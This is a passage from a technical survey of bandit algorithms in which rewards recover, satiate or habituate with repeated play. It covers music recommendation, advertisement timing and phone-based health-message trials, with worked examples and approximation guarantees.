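where straight lines between the known points give A's reward for fractional gaps. This limit equals 5 + 7x when x is below 1/3, 7 + x when x is between 1/3 and 1/2, and 9 − 3x when x is above 1/2. It rises until x = 1/2 and falls from there on, so its highest value is 7.5. Alternating reaches that value, which makes it optimal.

With more arms, the same method chooses fractions x₁, x₂ and so on, adding up to at most 1, to maximize the sum of xᵢrᵢ(1/xᵢ). This relaxes the planning problem by ignoring whether a real schedule can space every arm evenly. Each term in the sum is concave in xᵢ, so standard methods can solve this concave relaxation quickly.

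A second way to check the answer also covers short horizons. A play of A after a gap of g rounds pays at most 5 + 2.5g, because A pays 6, 10, 12 and 12 for gaps of one to four, while the formula gives 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15. If A counts as just played when the run begins, its gaps over T rounds add up to at most T. A system that plays A N times then earns at most 5N + 2.5T from A and 5(T − N) from B, for a total of at most 7.5T. If A starts out fully rested, its first play can add at most 4.5 to that total.

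### When the arms get in each other's way

Two arms can alternate, but with three or more, the even spacing in the relaxation may be impossible. Suppose jazz, folk and techno each give a reward of 1 when fully rested, and recover in proportion to their rest. Jazz needs a gap of two rounds, folk a gap of three and techno a gap of six. The relaxation assigns them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the rounds, which uses every round, for an average reward of 1. No schedule achieves this, because jazz every second round and folk every third round would fall on the same round once in every six. The cycle jazz, folk, jazz, techno, jazz, folk averages 17/18 (about 0.94), because one of its two folk songs comes after a gap of only two and earns 2/3.

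Deciding whether such a timetable exists is the pinwheel problem, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. Each task i has a period aᵢ, and the problem is to decide whether a worker who does one task a day can do every task i at least once in any aᵢ consecutive days. Kleinberg and Mishra (2026), in *NP-Hardness and a PTAS for the Pinwheel Problem*, settled a long-standing question by proving that it is NP-hard. A method that solved every case in time polynomial in the size of the input could therefore be used to solve a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

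The result also applies to recharging bandits. Suppose the reciprocals of the periods aᵢ add up to exactly 1, as they do for periods 2, 3 and 6, and that pulling arm i after a gap of g rounds yields a reward of g/aᵢ, capped at 1. If a valid pinwheel timetable exists, it has no spare rounds, so each arm i is pulled exactly every aᵢ rounds and every pull yields 1. If none exists, some arm must repeatedly go unpulled for longer than its period. The extra gap adds no reward, and the freed rounds go to other arms that are pulled too early and yield less than 1. The best average reward is therefore 1 if and only if a timetable exists, so anyone who could always find the best plan could also solve the pinwheel problem.

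This is a worst-case result. Kleinberg and Mishra's construction uses periods that grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas a listener presumably recovers from a song within days. If ten genres each recover within six rounds, there are at most 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations of gaps, which a computer can search. With twenty genres there are up to 3.7 quadrillion, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as the number of genres grows, even when recovery times are short.

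### What simpler plans guarantee

For concave curves, the greedy policy always collects at least half of the best possible total reward. Laforgue and colleagues credit this result to Immorlica and Kleinberg. One proof bounds the rewards of the best schedule using those of the greedy one. Suppose the best schedule plays jazz in round s and next in round t. If the greedy policy has not played jazz since round s, then by round t it has rested jazz for at least as long as the best schedule has. It could have played jazz in round t, so the option it chose gives at least as large a reward as the best schedule gets in that round.

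If the greedy policy did play jazz in the meantime, those plays split the rest from s to t into shorter pieces. By concavity, the reward for the whole rest is at most the sum of the rewards for the pieces. The last piece is the rest jazz has had by round t under the greedy policy, so its reward is at most what the greedy policy earns in that round. The rewards for the earlier pieces add up to at most what the greedy policy earned from jazz between s and t. Over the whole run, this counts each greedy reward at most twice, so the best total is at most double the greedy total.

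The greedy policy's guarantee of half the optimal reward cannot be improved. Suppose arm A's reward equals the number of rounds since it was last played, up to 10, and arm B's reward is always 0.99. The greedy policy plays A in every round and averages 1 per round. Playing A every tenth round and B in between averages (10 + 9 × 0.99)/10 = 1.89 per round, and with longer recovery times the ratio of this average to the greedy policy's gets close to two.

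Periodic schedules can get much closer to the optimum. Immorlica and Kleinberg prove that for K arms and any fraction ε, some repeating schedule of length K/ε or more earns at least 1 − ε of the best long-run average. With ten genres, a repeating cycle of about 100 songs is enough to come within 10% of that average.

The planner still has to find that cycle, and Immorlica and Kleinberg give an approximation scheme for it. As Kleinberg and Mishra describe it, the scheme tries every short cycle for the arms that should be played often, leaving some rounds empty. It then fits the rarely played arms into the empty rounds. An arm played once in a thousand rounds yields nearly the same reward wherever its slot falls within a ten-round cycle, so only the number of empty rounds matters. Arms of intermediate frequency would blur the separation between frequent and rare arms, so the scheme leaves them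 out and loses a little reward. For a fixed approximation error ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of arms, but it grows doubly exponentially in 1/ε, according to *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*. The scheme is mainly evidence that a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time, and a music service would be unlikely to run it.

Kleinberg and Mishra extend the approach to the pinwheel problem, where every task must be scheduled. Their method either shows that no timetable exists or finds one that stretches every period by at most a chosen fraction. The best earlier polynomial-time methods needed to stretch periods to 9/7 of their original length. The new method is also impractical for small stretches, because its running time contains a tower of exponentials that grows taller as the permitted stretch shrinks.

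### Arms that become unavailable

Concavity rules out an arm that stays worthless while it rests and then recovers all at once. *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019) studies this case, in which each play makes an arm unavailable for a fixed number of rounds, after which it gives its usual reward again. Examples are a server that is busy with a job and a product that a recommender does not repeat within a week.

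Exact planning is hard here too, even with one play per round and fixed waiting times. *Combinatorial Blocking Bandits with Stochastic Delays* (2021) attributes this result to 2009 work by Sgall and colleagues. Basu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy, which plays the best arm available, still earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total in the long run.

In one constructed example, the greedy policy collects about a quarter less reward than a better plan. Two arms give a reward of 1 and can be played every fourth round, a third gives slightly less, say 0.98, and can be played every second round, and a fourth gives nothing. The greedy policy plays the two best arms, then the third, and then has only the fourth left, for a total of 2.98 every four rounds. The better plan plays the third arm after each of the two best arms, for a total of 3.96.

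Ranking arms by reward divided by waiting time can work badly, even though it accounts for how often each arm can be played. With ten arms that each give a reward of 1 and return every tenth round, a system can earn 1 in every round by rotating through them. If an eleventh arm is always available and gives 0.11, its ratio is 0.11, against 0.1 for each of the others, so a system following the rule always plays it and earns only 0.11 per round.

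### Curves of any rising shape

*Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards*, by Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, assumes only that a longer gap between choices of the same arm never lowers its reward, so it covers both gradual recovery and blocking. It also lets the system choose several arms per round. The motivating example is a live-stream seller who picks 50 products for each session from a pool of 500 and loses sales by promoting the same product on consecutive days.

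The greedy policy has no useful guarantee under such weak assumptions, so Simchi-Levi and colleagues play each arm at a fixed period instead. They round the periods to powers of two, which makes clashes easier to avoid. Arms with periods of 2, 4, 8 and 8 can be scheduled so that no two are due in the same round, but arms with periods of 2 and 3 will eventually clash under any schedule. Rounding loses some reward because it moves an arm away from its ideal gap between plays. With one arm played per round, the policy is guaranteed at least a quarter of the optimal reward. The guarantee improves as the number of arms played per round grows, because each clash then matters less.

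Papadigenopoulos, Caramanis and Shakkottai (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs*, raised the guarantee for one arm per round from a quarter to 1 − 1/e. They start from a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Each variable x(i, g) is the fraction of rounds in which the system plays arm i after a gap of g, and the program maximizes the sum of rᵢ(g)·x(i, g). The fractions can sum to at most 1 because each round has only one play. For each arm, the sum of g·x(i, g) can also be at most 1 because the gaps between its plays do not overlap. For arms A and B above, the best solution plays A after a gap of two in half of the rounds and B in the other half, which again gives 7.5.

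Papadigenopoulos and colleagues prove that the program has an optimal solution in which every arm in use, with at most one exception, has a single critical gap. For the exception, the algorithm picks a gap at random. The algorithm then gives every arm a random starting point and considers playing it once per critical gap. When several arms come up in the same round, it plays the one with the highest reward. An arm that misses its turn has rested longer by its next one, so its reward when played is always at least the planned amount.

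The loss comes from clashes, which leave other rounds empty. Suppose n equally good arms each have a critical gap of n. A perfect rotation would fill every round, but with random starting points, the probability that at least one arm comes up in a given round is 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 65% for ten arms and approaches 1 − 1/e as n grows. If the system plays 50 arms per round, as in the live-stream example, the corresponding figure is about 94%.

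These percentages are minimums over all possible curves. A service could usually do better by filling the empty rounds with whatever is available. *Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* (2023) still describes this algorithm as the state of the art for planning under general recovery curves.

### Learning how quickly people recover

A service that does not know the recovery curves can estimate the average reward for each arm at each gap, then plan with those estimates. This requires more data than an ordinary bandit does. For arm A, the service has to learn three numbers instead of one, and each sample of a long gap takes as many rounds as the gap, though the service can test other arms while it waits. Papadigenopoulos and colleagues use an algorithm that first samples every arm at every relevant gap, then commits to the plan that is best according to those estimates.

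Papadigenopoulos and colleagues, like Simchi-Levi and colleagues, measure regret against their own planning algorithm run with full knowledge of the curves. If that plan earns 63% of the optimum, a learner can have no regret by this measure and still fall 37% short of the optimum, however long it runs. Immorlica and Kleinberg compare their learner with a plan within ε of the best, and the learner's regret grows only as √T over T rounds. But their bound also contains a factor of 1/ε raised to a multiple of 1/ε. Even if the exponent were just 1/ε, this factor would be ten billion for ε = 0.1.

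Basu and colleagues compare their learner with the greedy policy and find that its regret grows only logarithmically with the horizon. Blocking helps with some of the exploration, because the learner has to play weaker arms when the best one is unavailable, and it gathers information about them as it does. An ordinary bandit algorithm would have to pass up the best arm to get that information.

If the reward changes smoothly with the gap, the service does not need separate data for every gap. *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019) assumes that each arm's reward curve is a random draw from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby gaps tend to have similar rewards. A response after a gap of nine rounds therefore also helps predict the rewards after gaps of eight and ten. If an algorithm treated every pair of arm and gap as a separate arm, its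 regret would grow with the square root of the number of gaps. With the Gaussian process, it grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. The curves can also fall with rest, which suits a television series that viewers abandon after too long a break. The regret guarantee is an average over the assumed distribution, so it offers little protection if real curves jump in ways the distribution makes unlikely.

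Pike-Burke and Grünewälder's algorithms compare all possible sequences of the next d choices, play the most promising one, and repeat. With ten genres and d = 5 there are 100,000 sequences, so they also propose a shortcut that searches only some of them. They measure regret by comparing each block of d choices with the best d choices available given the gaps since each genre was last chosen, even if the algorithm's earlier choices made those gaps unfavorable.

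A policy can have zero regret by this measure and still fall short of the best schedule, as the example with A and B shows. Suppose the system knows both curves and has just played A. With d = 1, it plays greedily and has zero regret, but earns 1.5 less per round than the best schedule. With d = 2, the best sequence is B, A, which earns 15 and leads to the optimal alternation. With d = 3, the best sequence is B, B, A, which earns 22, and repeating it averages 7.33 per round. Looking one round further ahead makes the result slightly worse because a three-round plan doesn't count the benefit of having A rested for the fourth round. Pike-Burke and Grünewälder prove that suitably long lookaheads do approach the best total, but the necessary length depends on the cycle of the optimal policy, which the system may not know.

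Cella and Cesa-Bianchi (2019), in *Stochastic Bandits with Delay-Dependent Payoffs*, make planning easier by restricting the choice of schedules. In their model, each arm has a baseline reward and a recovery time. An arm played again before it recovers loses a fraction f(g) of its baseline, where g is the gap since its last play and f is the same for all arms. The system ranks the arms by baseline and cycles through the best m, so it only has to learn the ranking and m. For arms A and B, playing only the better arm earns 6 per round, and alternating between the two earns 7.5. In general, these cycles give up some reward because they play every included arm equally often, whereas the best schedule may play one arm twice as often as the others.

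If the greedy policy starts with fully rested arms and plays r different arms before it first repeats one, the best playlist earns at least a fraction 1 − f(r) of the optimum in the long run. For example, if an arm played again after r rounds yields a fifth less than its baseline reward, the playlist earns at least 80% of the optimum.

The first songs on a new playlist arrive after gaps left by the old one, which distorts the measurements. Cella and Cesa-Bianchi's algorithm therefore plays each new playlist several times and discards the first pass. The number of switches grows only as k·ln ln T for k arms and T rounds, and ln ln T is still below 3 when T is a million. Once the algorithm has determined the ranking, its regret against the best playlist is of order √(kT), up to logarithmic factors.

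### Streaks and seasons

The models above treat the second jazz song in a row and the tenth alike, since the gap is one in both cases. Laforgue and colleagues replace the gap with a state that tracks the rounds since the arm's last switch, meaning the last time the system started or stopped playing it. Playing a resting arm sets its state to −1, and each further play in a row lowers it by one. When the system switches to another arm, the state becomes 1 and rises by one with each further round of rest.

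| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | Jazz | Jazz | Jazz | Folk | Folk | Jazz |
| State of jazz before the song | 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

The expected reward can be any function of this state with values between 0 and 1, provided it never rises as a streak gets longer. The reward from jazz can therefore fall with each song in the streak. During rest, the reward can rise, fall or fluctuate, so the model also fits things people want at regular intervals, such as a weekly quiz.

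Without concavity, the greedy policy can be arbitrarily bad. In an example from Laforgue and colleagues, one arm gives a reward of 1 after any rest and a tiny reward, say 0.01, when it has just been played. The other arm always gives 0. The greedy policy picks the first arm every round because 0.01 is more than 0, so the arm never rests and the total reward over 1,000 rounds is about 11. Alternating between the arms gives 500. Concavity excludes this case because it doesn't allow increments to grow, and here they grow from 0.01 to 0.99.

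Finding the best policy is NP-hard, but repeating a block of d choices can come close to its reward. Laforgue and colleagues prove that with K arms, some repeating block earns at most K/d less per round than the best policy, or (K + 2)/d less if rewards fall during a streak. Their proof takes d consecutive rounds of the best policy that earn at least its overall average. When the system repeats this block, the arms may start in different states than they did under the best policy. If rewards do not vary within a streak, this affects only the first play of each arm in the block, because the block determines all later states. Each first play loses at most 1, so each repetition loses at most K over d rounds.

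A badly chosen block length can lose nearly as much reward as the K/d bound allows. Suppose each of ten arms gives a reward of 1 if it was last played at least ten rounds ago, and 0 otherwise. Playing the arms in turn, in a repeating cycle of ten rounds, yields 1 every round. In a repeating cycle of 19 rounds, no arm can give a reward twice, because two gaps of at least ten rounds would take 20 rounds. The average reward is therefore at most 10/19, or about 0.53, while the bound allows it to fall to 0.47.

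The learning algorithm repeatedly chooses a block, plays it and updates its estimates. It leaves out the reward from the first play of each arm in a block, so that earlier plays cannot distort the estimates. Wrong starting states lose about KT/d in total, which is more when blocks are short. Longer blocks are harder to learn, and this adds a loss of about d√(KT). The two losses balance when d is proportional to T^(1/4), which gives regret of order KT^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Unlike most bounds for recovering arms, this one compares the learner with the best possible sequence of plays.

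To choose each block, the algorithm has to solve an optimization problem that is itself NP-hard. Laforgue and colleagues use a heuristic that found the exact solution in every case they tested, but the bound assumes an exact solver. The bound also has large constants. With five arms and rewards that do not vary within a streak, it falls below T, the most any policy could earn, only after roughly 70 million rounds.

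In the paper's simulation, one of five arms pays 0.95 after exactly three rounds of rest and nothing otherwise. Another pays 0.96 after at least nine rounds of rest and little before that, and the other three always pay 0.15. A greedy policy given all of these rewards collects 0.95 twice, then takes the 0.96 in round nine, when both arms are ready. The first arm then rests for too long and pays nothing. Playing it once for no reward would reset it, but the greedy policy never does this, so it never earns 0.95 again. The learning algorithm converges to playing that arm every fourth round, for an average of 0.35, compared with roughly 0.23 for the greedy policy.

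*Last Switch Dependent Bandits with Monotone Payoff Functions* considers the narrower case where rewards change in only one direction as rest continues. If more rest never lowers the reward, a planner can again settle a clash between arms by delaying one, which will yield at least as much later. Planners for recharging arms rely on this property. It doesn't hold in the simulation, where the arm with a reward of 0.95 yields nothing if it is played a single round late.

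The last switch still gives the model only a short memory. If a listener hears ten jazz songs and then one folk song, jazz is in state 1, just as it would be after one jazz song and one folk song. The model therefore predicts that she will enjoy the next jazz song equally, however many she heard before the folk song. If the effect of a long streak takes longer to fade, the service has to track a level of satiation that builds up with each song.

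## Satiation as a level that builds up and fades

An arm's satiation level rises each time the system plays it and falls with each round of rest. After equally long breaks, a listener who heard ten jazz songs in a row is still more satiated with jazz than one who heard a single jazz song. A model that uses only the time since the last play cannot represent this difference.

### The rebounding bandit

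The rebounding bandit of Leqi and colleagues gives every arm its own level. Leaving out noise for now, the level of one arm follows the rule

s(t+1) = γ(s(t) + u(t)).

Here s(t) is the arm's satiation level in round t, and u(t) is 1 if the system plays the arm in that round and 0 otherwise. The retention factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) is the share of satiation that carries over from one round to the next. The level starts at zero. Playing the arm in round t gives a reward of b − λs(t), where b is the base reward of a fully rested arm and λ is the amount by which one unit of satiation lowers the reward.

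Take b = 10, λ = 4 and γ = 0.5. If the system plays this arm in every round, the rewards fall by smaller and smaller steps:

| Play in a row | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation level before the play | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Reward | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

The level approaches 1, where each play adds as much as the halving removes. For general γ, the limit is γ/(1 − γ).

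After ten plays and one round of rest, the level is 0.50 and the arm gives 8. After one play and one round of rest, the level is 0.25 and the arm gives 9. The difference is larger when satiation lasts longer. With γ = 0.9, an arm takes between six and seven rounds to lose half its satiation, and the levels in the same two cases are 5.3 and 0.8.

The level is a sum in which a play from d rounds ago contributes γ^d. So when the system plays the same arm twice, d rounds apart, the first play lowers the reward of the second by λγ^d, whatever happened in between. The total reward of any schedule is the sum of the base rewards minus λγ^d for every pair of plays of the same arm, where d is the number of rounds from one play to the other.

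### When rotation is best

Counting losses this way shows why a system with identical arms should rotate through them. Suppose arms A and B both follow the example above. Over four rounds, A, A, B, B earns 36, A, B, B, A earns 37.5, and A, B, A, B earns the most, 38, because it never plays the same arm twice in a row. If the system keeps alternating, the satiation level before each play approaches 1/3 and the reward per play approaches 8.67. With three identical arms in rotation, the reward per play approaches 9.43.

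Leqi and colleagues prove that cycling through K identical arms in a fixed order is optimal for every horizon. The greedy policy does this because the arm that has rested longest always gives the highest reward. A service that knows its arms are identical can therefore follow the optimal policy without knowing b, λ or γ. Marketing researchers have found that people switch between brands even after accounting for price, design and promotion, and Leqi and colleagues note that rotation matches this behaviour. People may also switch because they enjoy the change itself, but the model leaves this out.

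The greedy policy can fail when the arms differ. Suppose jazz follows the example and folk always gives a reward of 7. The greedy policy eventually repeats the cycle jazz, jazz, folk, with rewards of 8.29, 7.14 and 7, for an average of 7.48. Alternating between jazz and folk gives a higher average of 7.83. The second jazz song in the greedy cycle earns slightly more than folk would have, but it also makes the listener more tired of later jazz songs.

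The cycle jazz, folk, jazz, folk, folk averages 7.84, which is better than even alternating. Finding the best plan is hard in general because an arm's satiation level depends on its whole history. With five arms and 30 rounds, there are about 10²¹ possible sequences. Leqi and colleagues found the best plan for one such case in 1,610 seconds with a commercial optimization program.

Their alternative is to plan w rounds at a time, as in the lookahead algorithms of Pike-Burke and Grünewälder. In the five-arm case, the program found the plans for every w from 1 to 15 within two seconds, and their total rewards were similar to the best plan's. In the example with jazz and folk, w = 2 is enough to reach an average of 7.83. The policy starts with two jazz songs, because its first plan doesn't account for later rounds, and then alternates between folk and jazz.

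The loss from this short-sightedness is limited because satiation fades. A block of w rounds may leave the listener more tired than the best plan would, but with λ = 4 and γ = 0.5, a level never exceeds 1. The extra satiation therefore lowers the reward by at most 4 in the next round, 2 in the round after, and less than 8 in total. The general limit is λγ/(1 − γ)² per block, using the largest λ and γ of any arm. Over 1,000 rounds with w = 10, the policy loses at most 800. If w is about √T, the total loss grows no faster than √T. The guarantee is useless for short blocks when satiation fades slowly. With γ = 0.9, the limit is 360 per block, which is more than the total reward ten songs could give.

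### Learning from a streak

In the full model, a random shock also changes each arm's level in every round after its first play. The shock represents incidental influences, such as hearing a song in a shop, and fades at the same rate as satiation from a play. The service does not observe these shocks while an arm rests, so it cannot know the arm's current level even if it knows γ and λ.

Leqi and colleagues' learning algorithm, Explore-Estimate-Plan, first plays each arm many times in a row, using about T^(2/3) rounds in total. With five genres and 1,000 rounds, that means about 20 songs from each genre in turn. It then estimates γ and λ for each arm and, for the remaining rounds, plans w rounds at a time as if those estimates were correct.

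The estimation stage uses how far each reward falls below the first. In the example, the rewards 10, 8, 7 and 6.5 give drops of 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, and each drop after the first is half the previous one plus 2. In general, the next drop is γ times the current drop plus λγ, apart from the random shock. The algorithm fits a straight line to the pairs of consecutive drops, takes the slope as γ, and divides the intercept by the slope to get λ. In the example, γ is 0.5 and λ is 2/0.5 = 4. With n pairs, the estimation errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

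This works because the first play of an arm reveals exactly what its base reward is, and every later play reveals the satiation level. A service that records only whether a listener finishes each song would have to average many responses to measure a single drop in reward, and her satiation level would change while the service collected those responses.

The method also starts planning before it has observed any recovery. It estimates γ from how quickly the rewards level off during a streak, and the model assumes that the same γ sets the speed of recovery. If the streak had permanently lowered the listener's liking for jazz from 10 towards 6, the rewards could still have been 10, 8, 7 and 6.5. The algorithm would make the same estimates and predict that jazz will be worth nearly 10 again after a few rounds of rest. It does not revise its estimates when later responses contradict them.

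Leqi and colleagues prove that the algorithm's regret is at most of order √K·T^(2/3)·log T. They measure regret block by block, as Pike-Burke and Grünewälder do, so a learner that has satiated the listener on every genre is compared only with what is still achievable from that state. The comparison also includes only sequences fixed at the start of a block, which cannot react to shocks within it.

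The experiments used five simulated arms with retention factors from 0.5 to 0.8. The estimation errors shrank at the predicted rate, and regret grew roughly as T^(2/3) for horizons T of 60 to 400 rounds. Since the simulated listeners followed the model exactly, these results support the theorems but provide no evidence about how people's interest fades.

### Habituation in health trials

Explore-Estimate-Plan has to learn how fast people tire and recover. The ROGUE framework ("reducing or gaining unknown efficacy"), which Mintz and co-authors introduced in 2020, treats those rates as known and learns how well each option works. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz, Carpenter and Buman, 2025) adapts ROGUE to trials of health messages sent by phone.

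In the linear version, each arm has a state x that follows

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + k,

and playing the arm gives an expected reward of C·x(t) + D·θ. The system knows the constants A, B, C, D and k. It does not know the starting state or θ, which measures how well the message works apart from any habituation. Without its random shocks, the rebounding bandit has the same form, with A and B equal to γ, k equal to 0, C equal to −λ and D·θ equal to b. ROGUE is more flexible because a play can also raise later rewards, depending on the signs of B and C.

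Li and colleagues learn θ and the state with Thompson sampling, which chooses arms using random draws from the current probability distribution over the unknown quantities. In each round, their algorithm, ROGUE-TS, draws a θ and a state for every arm and plays the arm with the highest reward under those draws. It then uses the response to update the distribution for that arm, and moves the states of all the arms forward one round using the known rule. Its regret is at most of order T^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor.

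ROGUE-TS chooses actions based only on the next reward, so it does not plan rests. Leqi and colleagues point out that the regret Mintz and co-authors use also looks only one step ahead. A system can therefore do well by this measure even if it sends a message as soon as sending is slightly better than silence, when waiting another hour would have made the message much more effective.

Li and colleagues are interested in micro-randomized trials, in which each participant receives a randomly chosen message, or none, at many points during the day. The researchers want to help each participant as the trial goes on, and to find out afterwards whether each message works for people in general. A bandit algorithm that quickly stops sending a message that seems ineffective serves the first aim, but it leaves too little data to judge whether that message works in general.

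Their solution is to set a minimum probability for every arm in every round. The algorithm computes its usual probabilities and then changes them as little as possible to respect the minimum. The necessary minimum is

(1/T)·[(1 + |A|)/(1 − |A|) + 2σ²z²/(N·D²·Δ²)],

where N is the number of participants, σ² is the variance of the rewards, Δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and z depends on the error rates the researchers will accept. More participants, more rounds or a larger effect all reduce it.

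The term with A is there because the starting state is unknown. If habituation fades quickly, the starting state soon stops mattering, and any remaining effect must be the message's own. If it fades slowly, a bad message is hard to tell from a good one that the participant was already tired of. For 15 participants, 90 rounds, σ = 1.5, D = 1, Δ = 1 and the error rates in one of the paper's simulations, the minimum is 7% when A is 0.5 and 25% when A is 0.9. With three messages, a minimum of 25% for each leaves at most half of the rounds for the one the algorithm considers best.

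Li and colleagues tested the method with data from a trial on workplace sitting. Every 30 minutes during an eight-hour working day, participants received either no message, a prompt to stand up or a prompt to move. The reward was the reduction in sitting time from the half hour before the decision to the half hour after it. The researchers fitted the linear model to the trial data and used the fitted model to simulate participants. Each run had 1,000 decisions, which is about 62 working days at 16 decisions a day, although the paper describes it as roughly a month.

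ROGUE-TS had higher rewards and lower regret than two algorithms that don't model habituation. The paper reports that it led to nearly one minute less sitting per half hour than the next best algorithm. The next best algorithm is presumably one that doesn't model habituation, because the paper also describes the rewards of ROGUE-TS as close throughout to those of ROGUE-UCB, an earlier algorithm for the same framework.

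In a second simulation based on the same trial, the estimated effects were 0.39 for no message, 1.15 for the prompt to stand and 0.84 for the prompt to move. Without a minimum probability, ROGUE-TS and ROGUE-UCB had low regret but could not detect these differences reliably enough. With a minimum probability, they detected the differences reliably enough and still had less regret than choosing every message equally often. The trial data come from real office workers, unlike the data in the rebounding-bandit experiments. But the algorithms were compared on simulated workers who habituate linearly, so this test does not show that the algorithms would reduce sitting in an actual office.

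### Timing a fixed number of advertisements

An advertiser often has a single message and has to decide when to repeat it. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, study this problem for a period of known length T, such as one film. Their model combines a count that never fades with an annoyance that does. The ith ad, shown at time tᵢ, gives a reward of

B(i) − c·(sum of δ^(tᵢ − tⱼ) over all earlier ads j).

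B(i) depends only on how many ads the viewer has seen. It represents the mere-exposure effect, which makes repeated ads more likeable but weakens with repetition. The constant c sets the strength of the annoyance, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the share of annoyance that remains after one unit of time.

Darmasubramanian and colleagues call the annoyance "operant conditioning", but psychologists normally use that term for learning from consequences, as when an animal presses a lever more often because pressing it brings food. Nothing in the model corresponds to an action by the viewer or its consequence. The paper acknowledges that the term may have other connotations and explains that it refers to annoyance or satiation from repeated exposure, which is closer to the satiation level of the rebounding bandit.

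The mathematics is also the same. For a fixed number of ads, the B terms add up to the same total whatever the timing, so the best schedule minimizes the sum of δ^d over all pairs of ads, where d is the time between them. A rebounding bandit similarly loses λγ^d for each pair of plays. The first ad always belongs at the start of the period, because moving it earlier takes it further from all the others. By the same argument, the last ad belongs at the end.

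The best times for the other ads depend on how quickly annoyance fades. For four ads in an hour, the solution is as follows:

| Share of annoyance left after one minute (δ) | Time for annoyance to halve | Best times for the four ads, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 minutes | 0, 19.6, 40.4, 60 |
| 0.97 | 23 minutes | 0, 14.6, 45.4, 60 |
| 0.98 | 34 minutes | 0, 10.2, 49.8, 60 |
| 0.99 | 69 minutes | 0, 0, 60, 60 |

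When annoyance fades fast, only neighbouring ads affect each other noticeably, and nearly equal gaps keep neighbours as far apart as possible. When it fades slowly, the annoyance each pair of ads adds falls almost linearly with the distance between them. Minimizing the total is then nearly the same as maximizing the sum of the distances between all pairs, which is achieved by putting half the ads at each end. With more ads, the clusters at the ends grow as δ rises, and the remaining ads stay evenly spaced between them.

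The clusters depend on treating the hour as isolated, so that no earlier annoyance affects the first ad and annoyance left over at the end doesn't count. If the same schedule repeated every hour without a break, the two ads at minute 60 would coincide with the two at minute 0 of the next hour, and the viewer would get four at once. Equal spacing is then best for every δ. Over one cycle, the gaps between each ad and the ad m places later always add up to m hours. Because δ^d is a convex function of the gap d, the annoyance summed over these gaps is smallest when they are equal. This holds for every m, so spacing the ads 15 minutes apart minimizes total annoyance.

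Clusters at both ends are therefore an artefact of the finite period if people go straight on to another episode, or if a feed has no natural end. Within the model, they can be right for an evening film, because with δ = 0.98 per minute, an eight-hour night reduces the annoyance to less than a ten-thousandth of its original level, so the next evening starts afresh. But the model doesn't account for viewers who are annoyed by the final cluster and don't come back the next day.

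Clusters also require several ads to run at the same instant. Darmasubramanian and colleagues extend their result to ads that take time, but only when the best schedule has one ad at each end.

The evidence cited for the model is indirect. In an experiment by Freeman and co-authors with 327 participants, ads in the middle of a video caused more anger than ads before it, and a podcast study with 129 participants had similar results. Interruption could explain both findings, but the model does not include it. If a period has only one ad, the model predicts no annoyance whether the ad comes before the video or halfway through.

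They also cite estimates of δ between 0.7 and 0.99, with 0.98 as a typical real-world value, but they don't give the unit of time. A δ of 0.98 means that annoyance halves in 34 minutes if the unit is a minute, and in more than a month if it is a day. The choice between even spacing and clusters depends on which unit is right.

The paper's tests are simulations of its own model, including a 100-minute film with 15 ads and an hour of music with six. The near-optimal schedule caused less annoyance than even spacing, random placement or putting half the ads at each end, which is expected because the schedule and the simulations are based on the same equation. The gains were small. With four ads and δ = 0.98, the best schedule reduces annoyance by less than 3% compared with even spacing. Darmasubramanian and colleagues argue that small differences can matter greatly for revenue and for keeping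 customers, but they have no data on either.

### Songs that share features

In both the rebounding bandit and ROGUE, one arm's satiation does not affect another's. Leqi and colleagues mention a diner who, after too much pizza at one restaurant, would avoid other pizzerias too, but leave such links to future work. In *Linear Bandits with Memory*, Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi (2023) describe each song by a list of features, so that playing it also affects songs with similar features.

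In an ordinary linear bandit, a song is a vector a, the listener's tastes are an unknown vector θ, and the expected reward is their inner product, which is high when the song's features match her tastes. Clerici and colleagues insert a matrix between the two that depends on the last m songs:

expected reward = aᵀ(I + a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₘaₘᵀ)^α θ.

Here a₁ to aₘ are the last m songs. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The exponent α (γ in the paper) determines whether repetition lowers or raises the reward.

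The formula is easiest to read when each song belongs entirely to one genre. The reward is then the genre's original reward multiplied by (1 + n)^α, where n is the number of songs from that genre among the last m. If the original reward is 10, it changes as follows:

| Exponent α | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 10 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
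| 0.5 | 10 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

A negative exponent makes the arms rot, zero gives an ordinary linear bandit, and a positive exponent makes the arms rise. If m is infinite, the change is permanent, as in the rotting and rising bandits described earlier. If m is finite, the reward returns to its original value once the genre has been absent for m rounds.

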